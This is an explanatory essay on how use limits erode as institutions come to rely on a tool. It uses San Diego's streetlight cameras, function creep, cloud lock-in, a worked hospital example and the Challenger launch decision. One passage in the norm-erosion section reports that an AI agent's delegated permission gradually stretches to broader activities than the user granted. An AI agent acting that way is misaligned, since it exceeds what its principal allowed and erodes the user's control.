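# How limits on use erode when institutions come to depend on a capability

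## What it means for a limit on use to erode

Governments, companies and other institutions often adopt a powerful tool on terms that state what it may and may not be used for. Over the years they may come to rely on the tool, and the terms may loosen until people treat a use that was originally ruled out as routine. Often nobody can point to a day when anyone decided on the change. Arguments about American surveillance after 2001, drone strikes, cloud computing contracts with militaries and, in 2026, the military use of AI models all concern some version of this process.

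In December 2016 the city council of San Diego, California, approved a $30 million plan to fit thousands of streetlights with energy-saving lamps and sensors. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reported in 2019 that city staff had presented the sensors as a way to study traffic and pedestrians, and that policing never came up. The sensors included cameras, and in August 2018 detectives investigating a fatal shooting noticed one above the scene and obtained its footage. A year later, police had viewed such video in more than 140 investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019). Two councilmen who had voted for the streetlights learned of the police access only when a reporter contacted them.

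### Norms, limits and dependence

A *use norm* is a shared standard, written or not, about which uses of a capability are acceptable. San Diego began with an unwritten norm that its streetlights were for saving energy and counting traffic. A *limit* is a use norm that someone has stated as a restriction, for example in a law, a policy, a contract or the rules a supplier sets for its customers. San Diego did not state a limit until May 2019, months after police had begun to use the cameras, when a city fact sheet confined police requests for video to investigations of serious crimes.

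*Dependence* means more than liking a tool; a dependent institution could not give up a capability without serious harm to work it regards as essential. Lieutenant Jeffrey Jordon, who oversaw the streetlight program for the police department, told Voice of San Diego about being "hooked" after the first case. By 2020 the department was reportedly willing to pay $7 million to keep the sensors running for a few years (Goodman and Paul, 2020, *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*). The city still decided that September to switch them off, so refusal was possible despite the strong attachment. But the city could not disable the cameras without also turning off the lights, and the vendor would not fix this until the city had met its financial commitments.

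*Norm erosion* is the weakening of a use norm through steps that nobody openly decided on as a change of the norm. A detective decides to ask for a recording and a supervisor decides to approve the request, but nobody decides that the norm should now be different. One way this happens is *normalization of deviance*, in which departures repeated without disaster come to count as normal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to AI agents, describes the same thing on a small scale. A user gives an agent permission for one purpose, and the permission gradually stretches to broader activities, although the user never grants anything further.

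### Function creep

The closest established idea is *function creep*, the spread of a system to purposes beyond the one people accepted it for. Writers on surveillance and technology used the phrase for years without defining it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

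A system's "proper activity" is what it is for, which is narrower than what its hardware can do. A streetlight camera could always record a shooting, but people can disagree about whether recording shootings was part of its purpose.

Koops calls the change imperceptible because it looks linear, a little more of the same each time, when in fact the system has become a different kind of thing. The first San Diego request followed a killing, when few people would have objected, and the fortieth hardly differed from the thirty-ninth. Yet over the course of these requests, a traffic counter became a video archive that detectives consulted as often as 20 times a month.

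The word "therewith" means that the change is contestable because it was imperceptible. A change of kind calls for discussion, and if nobody recognized it as one, the people affected can still demand the discussion that never took place. An earlier abstract of the article, available as The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, uses this point to separate creep from innovation. An innovation may alter a system just as much, but creep also causes concern because nobody has sufficiently acknowledged the alteration as something to discuss. If San Diego had told its residents in 2018 that the streetlights would now help the police, Koops's term would fit the case badly, regardless of the plan's merits.

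According to Koops, someone who calls a change "function creep" is asserting that an apparent change of degree was really a change of kind, and is asking for a debate about it. That debate may find the change acceptable or unacceptable, so a "contestable" change is not necessarily wrong.

Norm erosion is a broader concept than function creep. A norm about when soldiers may use force can erode with no data-processing system involved. A system can also keep its function while the balance within that function shifts. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) makes this distinction for welfare software. It describes creep as expansion into new tasks, a concept that does not explain a change of direction within an unchanged purpose. For example, a benefits office's software might still "administer benefits" on paper but now be used mostly to look for fraud, a change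 claimants would notice at once.

### Four ways a limit can change

A limit can weaken without anyone changing its text. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen sort institutional change into four types by what happens to the old rules and whether new ones are introduced. These types also apply to limits on use, with one adjustment. Suppose a public library lets its staff search lending records only to recover overdue books.

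| What happens to the limit | Mahoney and Thelen's term | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the text | Displacement | The board repeals the rule and opens the records to the police. |
| Someone layers exceptions on it | Layering | The board keeps the rule but adds an exception for missing children, then one for fraud, then one for "urgent requests". |
| People reinterpret its words | Conversion | Staff decide that tracking a borrower who might not return a book counts as "recovering" it. |
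| The text stays the same while the capability outgrows it | Drift | New software chases overdue books by profiling everything each borrower reads. |

The adjustment concerns drift, which for Mahoney and Thelen happens when conditions around a rule change and the people in charge leave the rule as it was. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for instance, declined to move parliamentary seats toward the cities as the population moved there, and its inaction helped it stay dominant. With a limit on use, the tool itself is often what changes. In 2019 San Diego's cameras were not sophisticated enough to recognize faces or read license plates, which partly limited how they could be used. The next generation of hardware would have removed that limit without any change in policy.

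In their account, the type of change depends on whether defenders of the old rule can block change and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it. When defenders are weak, opponents tend to replace a tightly drawn rule, but if the rule leaves plenty of discretion, they can keep the text and use it for new purposes. Strong defenders can prevent both, but they have more trouble preventing additions to the rule or neglect of it. Social democrats across Europe, for example, stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary supplementary schemes. Drift is even harder to resist because defenders have to get the rule updated, and blocking proposals doesn't help with that. A promise never to repeal a limit therefore protects against only one of the four changes in the table.

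Better drafting helps less than one might hope. Mahoney and Thelen regard even formal rules as permanently ambiguous. No rule can be precise enough for every situation, and the people who write it cannot foresee every future one. Rules also rest on unwritten shared assumptions, and the people who apply them often did not design them. When the library board wrote its rule, profiling borrowers would have taken a clerk several months, so the board never forbade it.

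### Telling erosion from deliberate revision

Institutions are entitled to change their limits on use. A change is a *deliberate revision* rather than erosion if someone with the authority to make it decided on it, and the institution announced it and gave reasons.

The police use of San Diego's streetlights does badly on these tests. The department posted its procedures online in March 2019, about seven months after the first use. Officials gave reasons, mainly that the footage solved crimes, but largely in reply to criticism. It is less clear whether the change was made with proper authority. City Hall had given permission, and the sustainability department wrote rules letting the police chief decide who could view raw video, but the council that had approved the streetlights took no part. Erik Caldwell, the city's deputy chief operating officer, later acknowledged that there had been a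 change when he said the city could have done better at "communicating the change".

The city's later decisions look different. In November 2023, the council approved streetlight cameras and automated license plate readers for the police department to operate (City of San Diego, *Smart Streetlight, License Plate Recognition Technologies Advancing Investigations*, 2024). The decision went well beyond anything the council had discussed in 2016, but it was a deliberate revision. On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to suspend the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the policy governing the streetlight cameras (Balc, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, 2026). The tests concern how a limit changed, not the direction of the change, so the 2023 loosening and the 2026 tightening both pass.

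The American driver's license has gone through both kinds of change. Schneier (2010), in *Security and Function Creep*, describes how it began as proof that its holder could drive, gradually became proof of age as bars and liquor stores found it convenient, and was then turned by a statute, the Real ID Act, into a check against terrorist watch lists. Schneier worries most about changes that happen in the background, because once people have pronounced a system secure for its first use, nobody can get a budget to re-examine it for the second, which then relies on an approval that covered only the first.

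Replacing a text usually passes the three tests, since somebody has to vote or sign. Reinterpretation can pass too if a court or council adopts the new reading in public, but not if staff adopt it in a meeting that no outsider hears about. A secret order from an official with the authority to issue it fails, even if there are good reasons for it, because the people who relied on the limit go on believing in it. Layering is harder to classify, because the library board may announce, justify and vote on every exception without ever asking whether what remains of the rule protects anyone. In that case the norm erodes even though each exception is a deliberate revision.

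### The need for a baseline

Claiming that a limit has eroded means comparing later use with an earlier practice or text, called the *baseline*. People can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether the limit has eroded because they use different baselines.

In San Diego, whether a limit eroded depends on the baseline. Goodman and Paul grant that the story looks like creep but argue that it was equally the opposite, data-gathering in plain sight. The contract made it likely from the start that the streetlights would host video cameras, and the packet that council members received in 2016 had "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" on the same page as "Parking". With the contract as baseline, the city got what it had bought. But Chris Cate, a councilman who voted for the project, remembered staff assuring him that police could not access the raw video, and against that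 baseline the police use was a reversal. The 2019 fact sheet, a third baseline, limited police use to serious crimes. That limit allowed the homicide cases but is hard to reconcile with May and June 2020, when police drew on the streetlights at least 35 times in five days around the Black Lives Matter protests and used the data to investigate offenses including misdemeanor vandalism.

The contract is the right baseline for judging whether anybody broke an agreement. What staff told the council is a better baseline for judging whether the public's representatives consented, since council members could agree only to what they understood.

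In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems because engineers build them to be adaptable, and that calling it an exception hides the question of who got to define the proper purpose. Kornweitz's example is a partnership between the UN's World Food Programme and Palantir, an American data analytics and defense company. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of feeding data to American agencies and would retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data. The workers had reason to be afraid even though the system's activity had not changed and so would not count as creep under Koops's definition.

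This objection is sound against anyone who presents a baseline as a neutral fact. But a claim of erosion still needs a baseline, because erosion is a departure from one. The claim should state which baseline it relies on and whose expectations that baseline reflects. European data protection law tries to fix the baseline in advance. It requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Kornweitz points out that what counts as incompatible is often unclear, and that national security can override the rule.

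### When the limit was a mistake

A baseline records what people once accepted, and they may have been wrong. San Diego detectives first turned to streetlight video after a shooting for which police had booked Jonathan Hernandez, 24, on suspicion of murder. The video showed that the man he shot had first attacked him with a metal and wood street sign, and prosecutors dropped the homicide charges. According to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), footage from the same network later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. Under a strict traffic-only limit, investigators could not have used either recording.

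Loose readings of a rule can also strengthen it. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which created an equal employment commission that was weak more or less by design. Officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Anyone who welcomes that result cannot object to all reinterpretation.

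Still, a good outcome does not show that erosion was the right way to reach it. Cate and Scott Sherman, the two councilmen who were surprised by the police access, both thought the footage could be useful to the police with the right oversight. If someone had asked them in 2016, they might well have said yes. They could also have set conditions on who could watch the video, for which crimes, and who would check the access log, but instead the police department drafted its own conditions.

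## How dependence forms and changes what refusal costs

San Diego's police came to depend on the streetlight cameras within about two years of first using them. Dependence often grows like this, through ordinary decisions that each make sense at the time. Eventually, an institution that refuses a new use of a tool may risk losing the old uses that nobody objects to.

### From option to necessity

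A hospital might try out an outside company's software for reading chest scans, under a contract that bars the company from using patients' scans to develop its other products. During the trial, radiologists would still read every scan themselves and check the software's results against their own. If the company went bankrupt overnight, the hospital would lose very little.

After the trial goes well, the hospital has the software sort every scan by urgency before a radiologist looks at it, and the emergency department plans its shifts around the faster results. When two radiologists retire, the hospital does not replace them, because the others can keep up. Trainees get less practice with unsorted scans than their teachers had. The hospital could still switch the software off, but it no longer has enough people who can do the work without it.

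The hospital also becomes tied to this particular product. Its insurer has approved a procedure that names the software, so a rival's program would need a new approval, and five years of results are stored in a format that only the company's programs can read. Management then writes the savings into next year's budget and agrees that the hospital will read scans for three small clinics, which now depend on the software too, perhaps without knowing it.

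Nobody at the hospital decided to become dependent, but each step raised the *exit cost*, the money, time and lost performance needed to stop using a capability or replace its supplier. The shortage of radiologists makes it hard to give up scan-reading software of any kind, while the file format and the insurer's approval make it hard to switch from this company's software to a rival's. The difference matters for limits because a hospital that cannot work without such software, but can easily choose among five suppliers, is well placed to hold any one of them to its contract.

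### Why early choices are hard to undo

Economists use the term *increasing returns* when each step along a path makes a further step along the same path more likely. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argues that the idea also explains much of political life. As the benefits of the current course grow relative to the alternatives, switching to an option that once looked just as good means giving up more.

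Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds, and a second red raises it to three quarters. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The proportions always settle, but the first few draws largely determine where. For the hospital, an early draw might be a chance event, such as a salesman calling in the right week.

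The economist W. Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson builds on, identified four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology. The first is a high set-up cost, which gives an organization that has already paid for installation and training a reason to keep the technology. The second is learning, since people get better at using what they already have. The third is coordination effects, which make a tool more useful as others adopt it, as when the three clinics start sending their scans in the same format. The fourth is that people try to pick the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Trainee radiologists, for example, will want to learn the program they expect to find at work.

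Arthur also noted that a given subsidy is more likely to change which technology prevails if it comes early. Objections to a tool are probably also more effective early. A doctor who dislikes the contract can stop the purchase during the trial with one persuasive memo, but five years later the doctor would also need a plan for replacing the radiologists.

Pierson answers an objection from the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubt that avoidable mistakes of this kind last long. They argue that if another technology would be better in the long run, investors can make money by backing it, so markets should usually adopt it. Pierson grants that this argument has considerable merit for companies choosing products, but replies that bad choices are harder to correct in politics. Competition and learning do less to weed them out, politicians have short time horizons, and political institutions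 are usually designed to be hard to change. This reply applies well to police forces and armies. A police department that buys the wrong cameras, for example, won't lose its work to a rival.

Increasing returns explain why an institution keeps a tool, but not why it would give up a limit on the tool's use. The hospital could be stuck with its software for decades and still enforce every term of the contract. The limit comes under pressure only if someone can use that reliance against the hospital.

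### Who gains power from dependence

*Resource dependence theory* deals with that part of the problem. Its standard statement is by the organizational researchers Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*. Organizations need resources that outsiders control, and the outsiders can use this control to influence what the organizations do. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the three factors that determine how dependent one organization is on another:

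- **Importance:** how much the organization needs the resource to keep operating.
- **Discretion:** how free the outsider is to decide who gets the resource and how they use it.
- **Alternatives:** how easily the organization could get the resource elsewhere.

Nienhüser writes in *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008) that a resource can account for a very small part of an organization's costs and still be critical, if the organization could not function without it. The hospital's scan-reading software, for example, might cost less than its laundry. The supplier's discretion over whether to provide the resource matters just as much as its importance. Every hospital needs electricity, but as Jaquette points out, an electric company cannot just refuse to sell it to an organization, so the need gives the company little say over what its customers do. A software company that is free to suspend an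 account at any time has far more say.

Pfeffer and Salancik took their core idea from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who in 1962 defined the power of B over A as equal to the dependence of A on B. This dependence increases with how much A wants something that B controls, and decreases as A finds other ways to get it. By this definition, the software company gained power over the hospital when the two radiologists retired, although the company did nothing.

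Nienhüser also reports that, according to the theory, an organization that gives in to one demand makes further demands more likely, because others see the first success as a sign that the next demand will work too.

Nienhüser judges that the evidence, on the whole, confirms resource dependence theory well. However, Pfeffer and Salancik describe several ways an organization can respond to pressure, such as complying, avoiding the demand or finding another source, but do not systematically work out when it will choose each one. The theory is therefore more reliable for identifying who is exposed to pressure than for predicting who will yield.

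### How rarely cloud customers leave

Cloud computing, in which organizations rent processing and storage in a provider's data centers, offers unusually good evidence on exit costs. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the market for almost two years. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, but fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a given year, according to the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Summary of final decision* (2025). The reasons included the fees that providers charged for moving data out, features that differ between providers, and staff whose skills do not transfer. The CMA concluded that such barriers "lock customers into their initial choice of provider".

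The research firm Jigsaw interviewed 60 people at 50 companies for its *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024). Interviewees compared switching cloud services to "moving house". A start-up might switch in a few weeks, but an established company could take months or years, typically running the old and new services side by side. The work also took technical staff away from their main jobs.

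The fees mattered less than one might expect, but they could be serious for organizations with a lot of data. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, a collection of customers' views, one customer says the fees never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes having to buy Amazon's own backup service, which lacked some features it wanted, because of what it might cost to send the data to another company. Its past storage decisions had narrowed its next choice, much as earlier draws affect later ones in Pierson's urn.

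The 1% figure doesn't directly measure how many customers feel trapped, because satisfied customers stay too, and most of Jigsaw's interviewees saw no strong reason to move. Many thought the main providers' services were about 80% the same. If they are right, even a modest exit cost would outweigh the benefit of moving. The figure also measures how often customers change supplier, and a company that moves from Amazon to Microsoft depends on cloud computing as much as before. The evidence does show that customers rarely leave a provider, so providers may not worry much when one threatens to.

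Public bodies face the same costs. The Cabinet Office, which sets the British government's purchasing policy, said that buyers already using a cloud service might historically have been less likely to take part in a competition, because changing provider could mean fees and engineering work. The CMA's *Appendix K* describes two official routes for buying cloud services. One lets a department award a contract directly, and the newer one requires a competition. Departments generally still prefer the direct route. Official policy is to "actively manage vendor lock-in", but a department that never invites other offers has little chance to find out how strong its lock-in is.

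Britain has since removed one of the barriers. In March, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop the fees for customers who leave, under voluntary commitments set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* that by October they had done so and had connected their data centers directly to rivals', starting with Google, but the regulator found that customers still faced barriers. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, consider eliminating the fees harmless but unproductive, and want lawmakers to tackle how providers bundle their products. That fits what customers had said about time and effort, but some moves take years, so six months is too short to judge the change. The regulator also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work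 of switching, at least somewhat. If they do, exit costs could fall even for customers who have done nothing to prepare.

### A worked example

Suppose the scan-reading company now offers the hospital a discount in return for lifting the limit in their contract. The company wants to use patients' scans to develop a new product. The numbers below are invented and could be in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

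The discount is worth 2 to the hospital. Crossing the limit carries an expected loss of 5, from lawsuits and from patients who stop trusting the hospital. Considered alone, the request is a bad deal, since the hospital would gain 2 and lose 5. But the managers think there is a 50% chance that the company will respond to a refusal by suspending the service, which would interrupt the ordinary scan reading that the contract permits. The cost of refusing is therefore the lost discount plus half the value of that permitted work:

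cost of refusal = value of the barred use + (chance of interruption × value of the permitted work)

The limit holds as long as this cost is lower than the expected loss from crossing it.

| | During the trial | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the permitted work | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of refusal | 2 + (0.5 × 1) = 2.5 | 2 + (0.5 × 10) = 7 |
| Expected loss from crossing the limit | 5 | 5 |
| Cheaper choice | Refuse | Agree |

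The tipping point comes when the permitted work is worth 6. In both columns, the managers think that sharing the scans would do 5 of harm and bring 2 of benefit, and they would answer a survey about patient privacy the same way they would have five years earlier. They agree to the request because they would now lose more by refusing.

The formula also shows what would make the limit hold again. With the permitted work still worth 10, the hospital would refuse if it put the chance of an interruption below 30%, perhaps because the contract required a year's notice before any suspension. It would also refuse if a backup program could take over most of the work. If that reduced the loss from an interruption from 10 to 4, refusal would cost 4, less than the 5 the hospital would lose by crossing the limit. A fine that raised the loss from crossing the limit above 7 would also lead the hospital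 to refuse.

Managers who look further ahead might refuse even without such help. If agreeing now led to a second, identical request that the hospital would also grant, the hospital would lose another 3 (the harm of 5 minus the discount of 2). The total loss from agreeing would then be 8, against 7 from refusing. But the manager who would have to explain a suspended service this month may have left by the time the second request comes.

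The example applies where decision makers weigh a limit against other losses. In those cases, pressure on the limit grows with the value of the permitted work. Some institutions instead treat certain limits as non-negotiable. A hospital, for instance, might refuse to trade patients' privacy for anything.

### Dependence in both directions

In the example, a supplier pushes against a limit that protects the buyer's patients. Often, though, the supplier sets the limit, such as a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of a product, and the buyer wants the limit removed.

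The buyer's reliance has two opposing effects. It gives the supplier leverage, because a customer that cannot quickly find another source has to take seriously a threat to end the relationship. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creating Value Together* describes this as the conventional case against depending on a business partner, who may use the threat to renegotiate terms. A supplier could use the same leverage to enforce its limits. But the buyer also has a strong motive to get rid of those limits, since they give an outsider grounds to cut off something essential. Because the Pentagon had difficulty replacing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, it had reason both to tolerate Anthropic's limits and to fight them.

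Nienhüser lists several responses that would suit such a buyer. It can develop a second source, or try to gain control over the organization that controls the resource. It can also make it look as if it has already met a demand, or suppress information showing that it hasn't. Suppressing information works best against a supplier that cannot see how customers use its product.

Suppliers also depend on buyers, usually for revenue. Suppose a company expects a customer's misuse of its product to do 5 worth of damage to its reputation, and sees a 50% chance of losing the customer if it enforces its policy. If the contract is worth 4, enforcement has an expected cost of 2, so the company should enforce the policy. If the contract is worth 20, the expected cost is 10, and the company has a financial reason to ignore the misuse. Pfeffer and Salancik used American defense contractors as a case study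 of how governments control organizations from outside. But a supplier may also depend on engineers who would resign if it dropped a limit, or on other customers who chose it for its principles.

When two sides need each other, each has power over the other, according to Jaquette's explanation of Emerson, and the two dependencies do not cancel out. Two organizations that barely need each other can argue openly about a limit and part ways, but two that cannot do without each other may both prefer wording that each can read in its own way.

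Emerson also described how people who have to meet a powerful partner's demands may adjust their values so that complying hurts less. After a few years of sharing scans, the hospital's managers in the worked example might sincerely put the harm at 3 instead of 5, partly because they had been complying.

### Real and believed dependence

An institution acts on what it believes an interruption would cost, and it may be wrong. Pfeffer and Salancik stress that organizations know their surroundings only by interpreting them, and, in Nienhüser's summary, that an organization's information systems direct attention toward some facts and away from others. If the hospital's managers believe that losing the software would cost 10 when the true figure is 4, they will estimate the cost of refusal at 7 and agree to the request. Refusing would actually have cost 4, so by their own standards they should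 have refused.

Jigsaw's interviews offer some evidence that customers' beliefs about switching differ from reality. Most participants had considered switching only as a hypothetical, and many expected problems they could not name, which put some of them off. Some companies in the sample had switched, so the barriers could be overcome with enough time and effort, but these companies typically found it harder and slower than they had anticipated. Companies that expect an easy move are more likely to attempt one, so those that switched may have been unusually optimistic from the start, and other customers could still be exaggerating their dependence. Because few customers have tested their expectations, the interviews do not show whether the typical customer overestimates or underestimates the difficulty of switching.

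The people best placed to make the estimate often have a stake in the answer. According to Nienhüser, resource dependence theory holds that departments that handle an organization's critical problems gain power inside it. Those departments have little interest in telling others about changes that would threaten their power. The hospital would probably ask the team that runs the scan-reading software whether the hospital could manage without it. American intelligence officials defended the bulk collection of phone records as vital, but official reviewers later found that it had contributed little.

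The hospital can estimate the cost of giving up the software better from a trial than from opinions. It could switch the software off for one quiet weekend a year and record how many scans its radiologists got through, or pay a rival company to process last month's scans and compare the results. British government guidance on cloud services suggests a cheaper precaution, keeping a team with experience of more than one provider. Such a team lowers the real exit cost and can tell managers when someone is overstating it.

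## How small departures become the new standard

When the hospital's managers in the worked example agreed to share patients' scans, they knew they were crossing a limit and expected it to do harm. Limits can also weaken among people who believe they are keeping them. Someone allows a small departure for a good reason, nothing bad happens, and the next reviewer compares the next request with that departure instead of with the original limit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance after studying how NASA kept launching shuttles even though rocket seals had come back damaged from earlier flights.

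### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, past a pair of rubber seals called O-rings. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned in an emergency teleconference that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning.

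Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) that NASA's engineers and managers had become convinced it was safe to fly after studying the damage and watching later missions succeed. In Vaughan's view, they were not knowingly gambling with lives to keep to a schedule, or playing "Russian roulette", as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan.

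The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When engineers first found erosion, in 1981, they ran tests and thought they understood what had happened, as Vaughan recounts in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. The next launch went well, but the erosion returned a few launches later. Each time, the second O-ring stopped the gas from escaping. Engineers also added heat-resistant putty as a sealant, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, such fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Redesigning the joint would have stalled the program, so NASA waived the O-ring requirements.

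Vaughan breaks each round of this process into five steps: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgment of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. The engineers did genuinely review the evidence each time, but they used the result of the previous review as their standard. At first they had to decide whether any erosion was acceptable, but later they had to decide only whether the latest erosion was much worse than the erosion on earlier safe flights. They came to treat damage, which had first shown them that the joint was not working as designed, as evidence that the joint could survive it.

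A clean record is some evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before that morning, so its chance of disaster on each flight was clearly not one in two. But a shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight would still have a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely. The record was an even poorer guide to a launch in freezing weather, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

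The seal erosion was also one problem among many. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that the shuttle was still experimental, although NASA treated it as a working vehicle, and that many of its parts showed anomalies on every mission. So a scorched seal did not look like the warning it seems in hindsight.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had reversed by 1986. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but by then those who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers did not have enough data on cold weather to do that, although under the earlier rule the same lack of data would have been a reason not to launch.

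NASA knew about this problem after the *Challenger* disaster but repeated it. Engineers had seen foam come loose on earlier shuttle flights and had come to regard it as normal. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after foam had struck its wing during launch. The accident board traced both disasters to the same features of NASA's organization.

The O-ring requirements were safety standards rather than limits on use. A failed seal destroys a rocket in front of television cameras, but if police officers search streetlight video for ever smaller offenses, the people they watch may never find out. A lack of problems last time is weak evidence that a rocket is safe, and even weaker evidence that a use is harmless when the people it harms cannot complain. A limit on use could therefore erode for much longer before anything exposes it.

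### Why one step makes the next easier

Warnings about slippery slopes often don't explain why one step would lead to the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several ways that accepting one policy can make a later, more objectionable one more likely. Three of them apply especially well to limits on use.

First, one step can lower the cost of the next. Once San Diego had paid for its streetlight cameras, a detective could get a recording of a shooting for almost nothing. This doesn't matter if cost was never the obstacle. A councilman who opposes police surveillance on principle will not change his vote because it has become cheap. Nor does one step make the next cheap if the new use needs expensive equipment of its own, as automated license plate reading did with San Diego's first cameras.

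A step can also change attitudes, because people tend to assume that what the law or their employer already allows is probably acceptable. Suppose the library from the earlier example starts opening its lending records to police looking for missing children. A librarian who joins a year later may conclude that the records were never very private. This effect is strongest among people who have no firm opinion and little time to form one. It is less likely among people who know the subject well, and it can reverse if the first step ends in a scandal.

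The third mechanism is tolerance of small changes. Suppose a reviewer at the library accepts any increase in record searches of up to 10% over the previous year. After eight 10% increases, the number of searches has more than doubled, even though the reviewer has followed the same rule every time. The mechanism fails when someone keeps comparing requests with a fixed baseline. A reviewer who allowed only 10% over the first year's figure would have refused the second increase. The mechanism also fails when a limit leaves no room for small steps. A ban on all searches by outsiders is easier to maintain than a ban on "excessive" ones, since even one search would plainly break it.

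The first step may still be right. Someone who rejects a harmless and useful policy to avoid what might follow also loses its benefits, which for the library's exception might include helping to find a child.

### Experiments on gradual change

The experiment that most directly tested tolerance of small changes is no longer reliable. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar that held about $10. People earned more by approving higher estimates but risked a fine. When the estimates rose to $14 by about 40 cents a round, people approved 52% of the inflated ones, compared with 24% when the estimates jumped to $14 at once.

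Bazerman has since disowned the paper. In February 2025, Bazerman reported on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind papers Francesca Gino co-wrote, that a direct replication had not confirmed the original results. The site also shows that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

Other work by Gino has led to a long legal dispute. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after an internal investigation found that research by her rested on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard without deciding whether there had been misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has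 asked the judge to reconsider one claim, and a counterclaim by Harvard is pending. The papers at issue date from 2012 to 2020 (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*), so the 2009 paper does not appear to be one of them. The 52% and 24% figures are unusable as evidence because of the failed replication.

*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence that gradual change matters, from four experiments. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 college students solved three rounds of math problems, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the worksheets showed the researchers who had taken too much. One group could take $2.50 per correct answer in every round. Another could take nothing in the first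 two rounds and $2.50 in the third. For the last group, the amount rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50, and these students cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

The group that could take $2.50 throughout had just as many paid rounds to practice cheating, so practice alone does not explain the difference. The researchers think that people find a 25-cent theft easy to excuse and then use the same excuse for larger ones. In another experiment, they prevented the cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. But the three groups had only 73 students in total, about 24 each, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than a doubling.

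Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found something close to the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. In the first of their four studies, 86 students played construction executives bidding for a public contract. Some could bribe the official who awarded it with a private vacation, which guaranteed an advantage in later rounds. Others could first offer a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and then the vacation. The odds that a player would offer the vacation were 4.82 times higher when the option came all at once, according to Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. For instance, if one in five players had offered it after the banquet, this ratio would mean that more than half offered it outright. The other three studies, including some with real money, had similar results.

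The design may explain part of this gap, because players on the gradual path had two chances to refuse. *Who Doesn't?* describes an earlier version of the game in which players who turned down the smaller bribe never reached the larger one. If 60% of people accept any given bribe, 60% will take a single large one, but only 36% will take a small one and then a large one. That alone would make the odds of taking the large bribe 2.7 times as high when it is offered abruptly.

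The researchers' explanation is that every corrupt act threatens a person's image of themselves as decent, so one big bribe is easier to live with than two. This restraint may be weaker in institutions, where different people often take the first and second steps. For example, a detective who asks for the fortieth recording did not have to justify the first. The result is also a reason not to watch only for slow change, because an emergency can give an institution the kind of single, tempting opportunity that Köbis and colleagues gave their players. The institution could then abandon a limit within hours.

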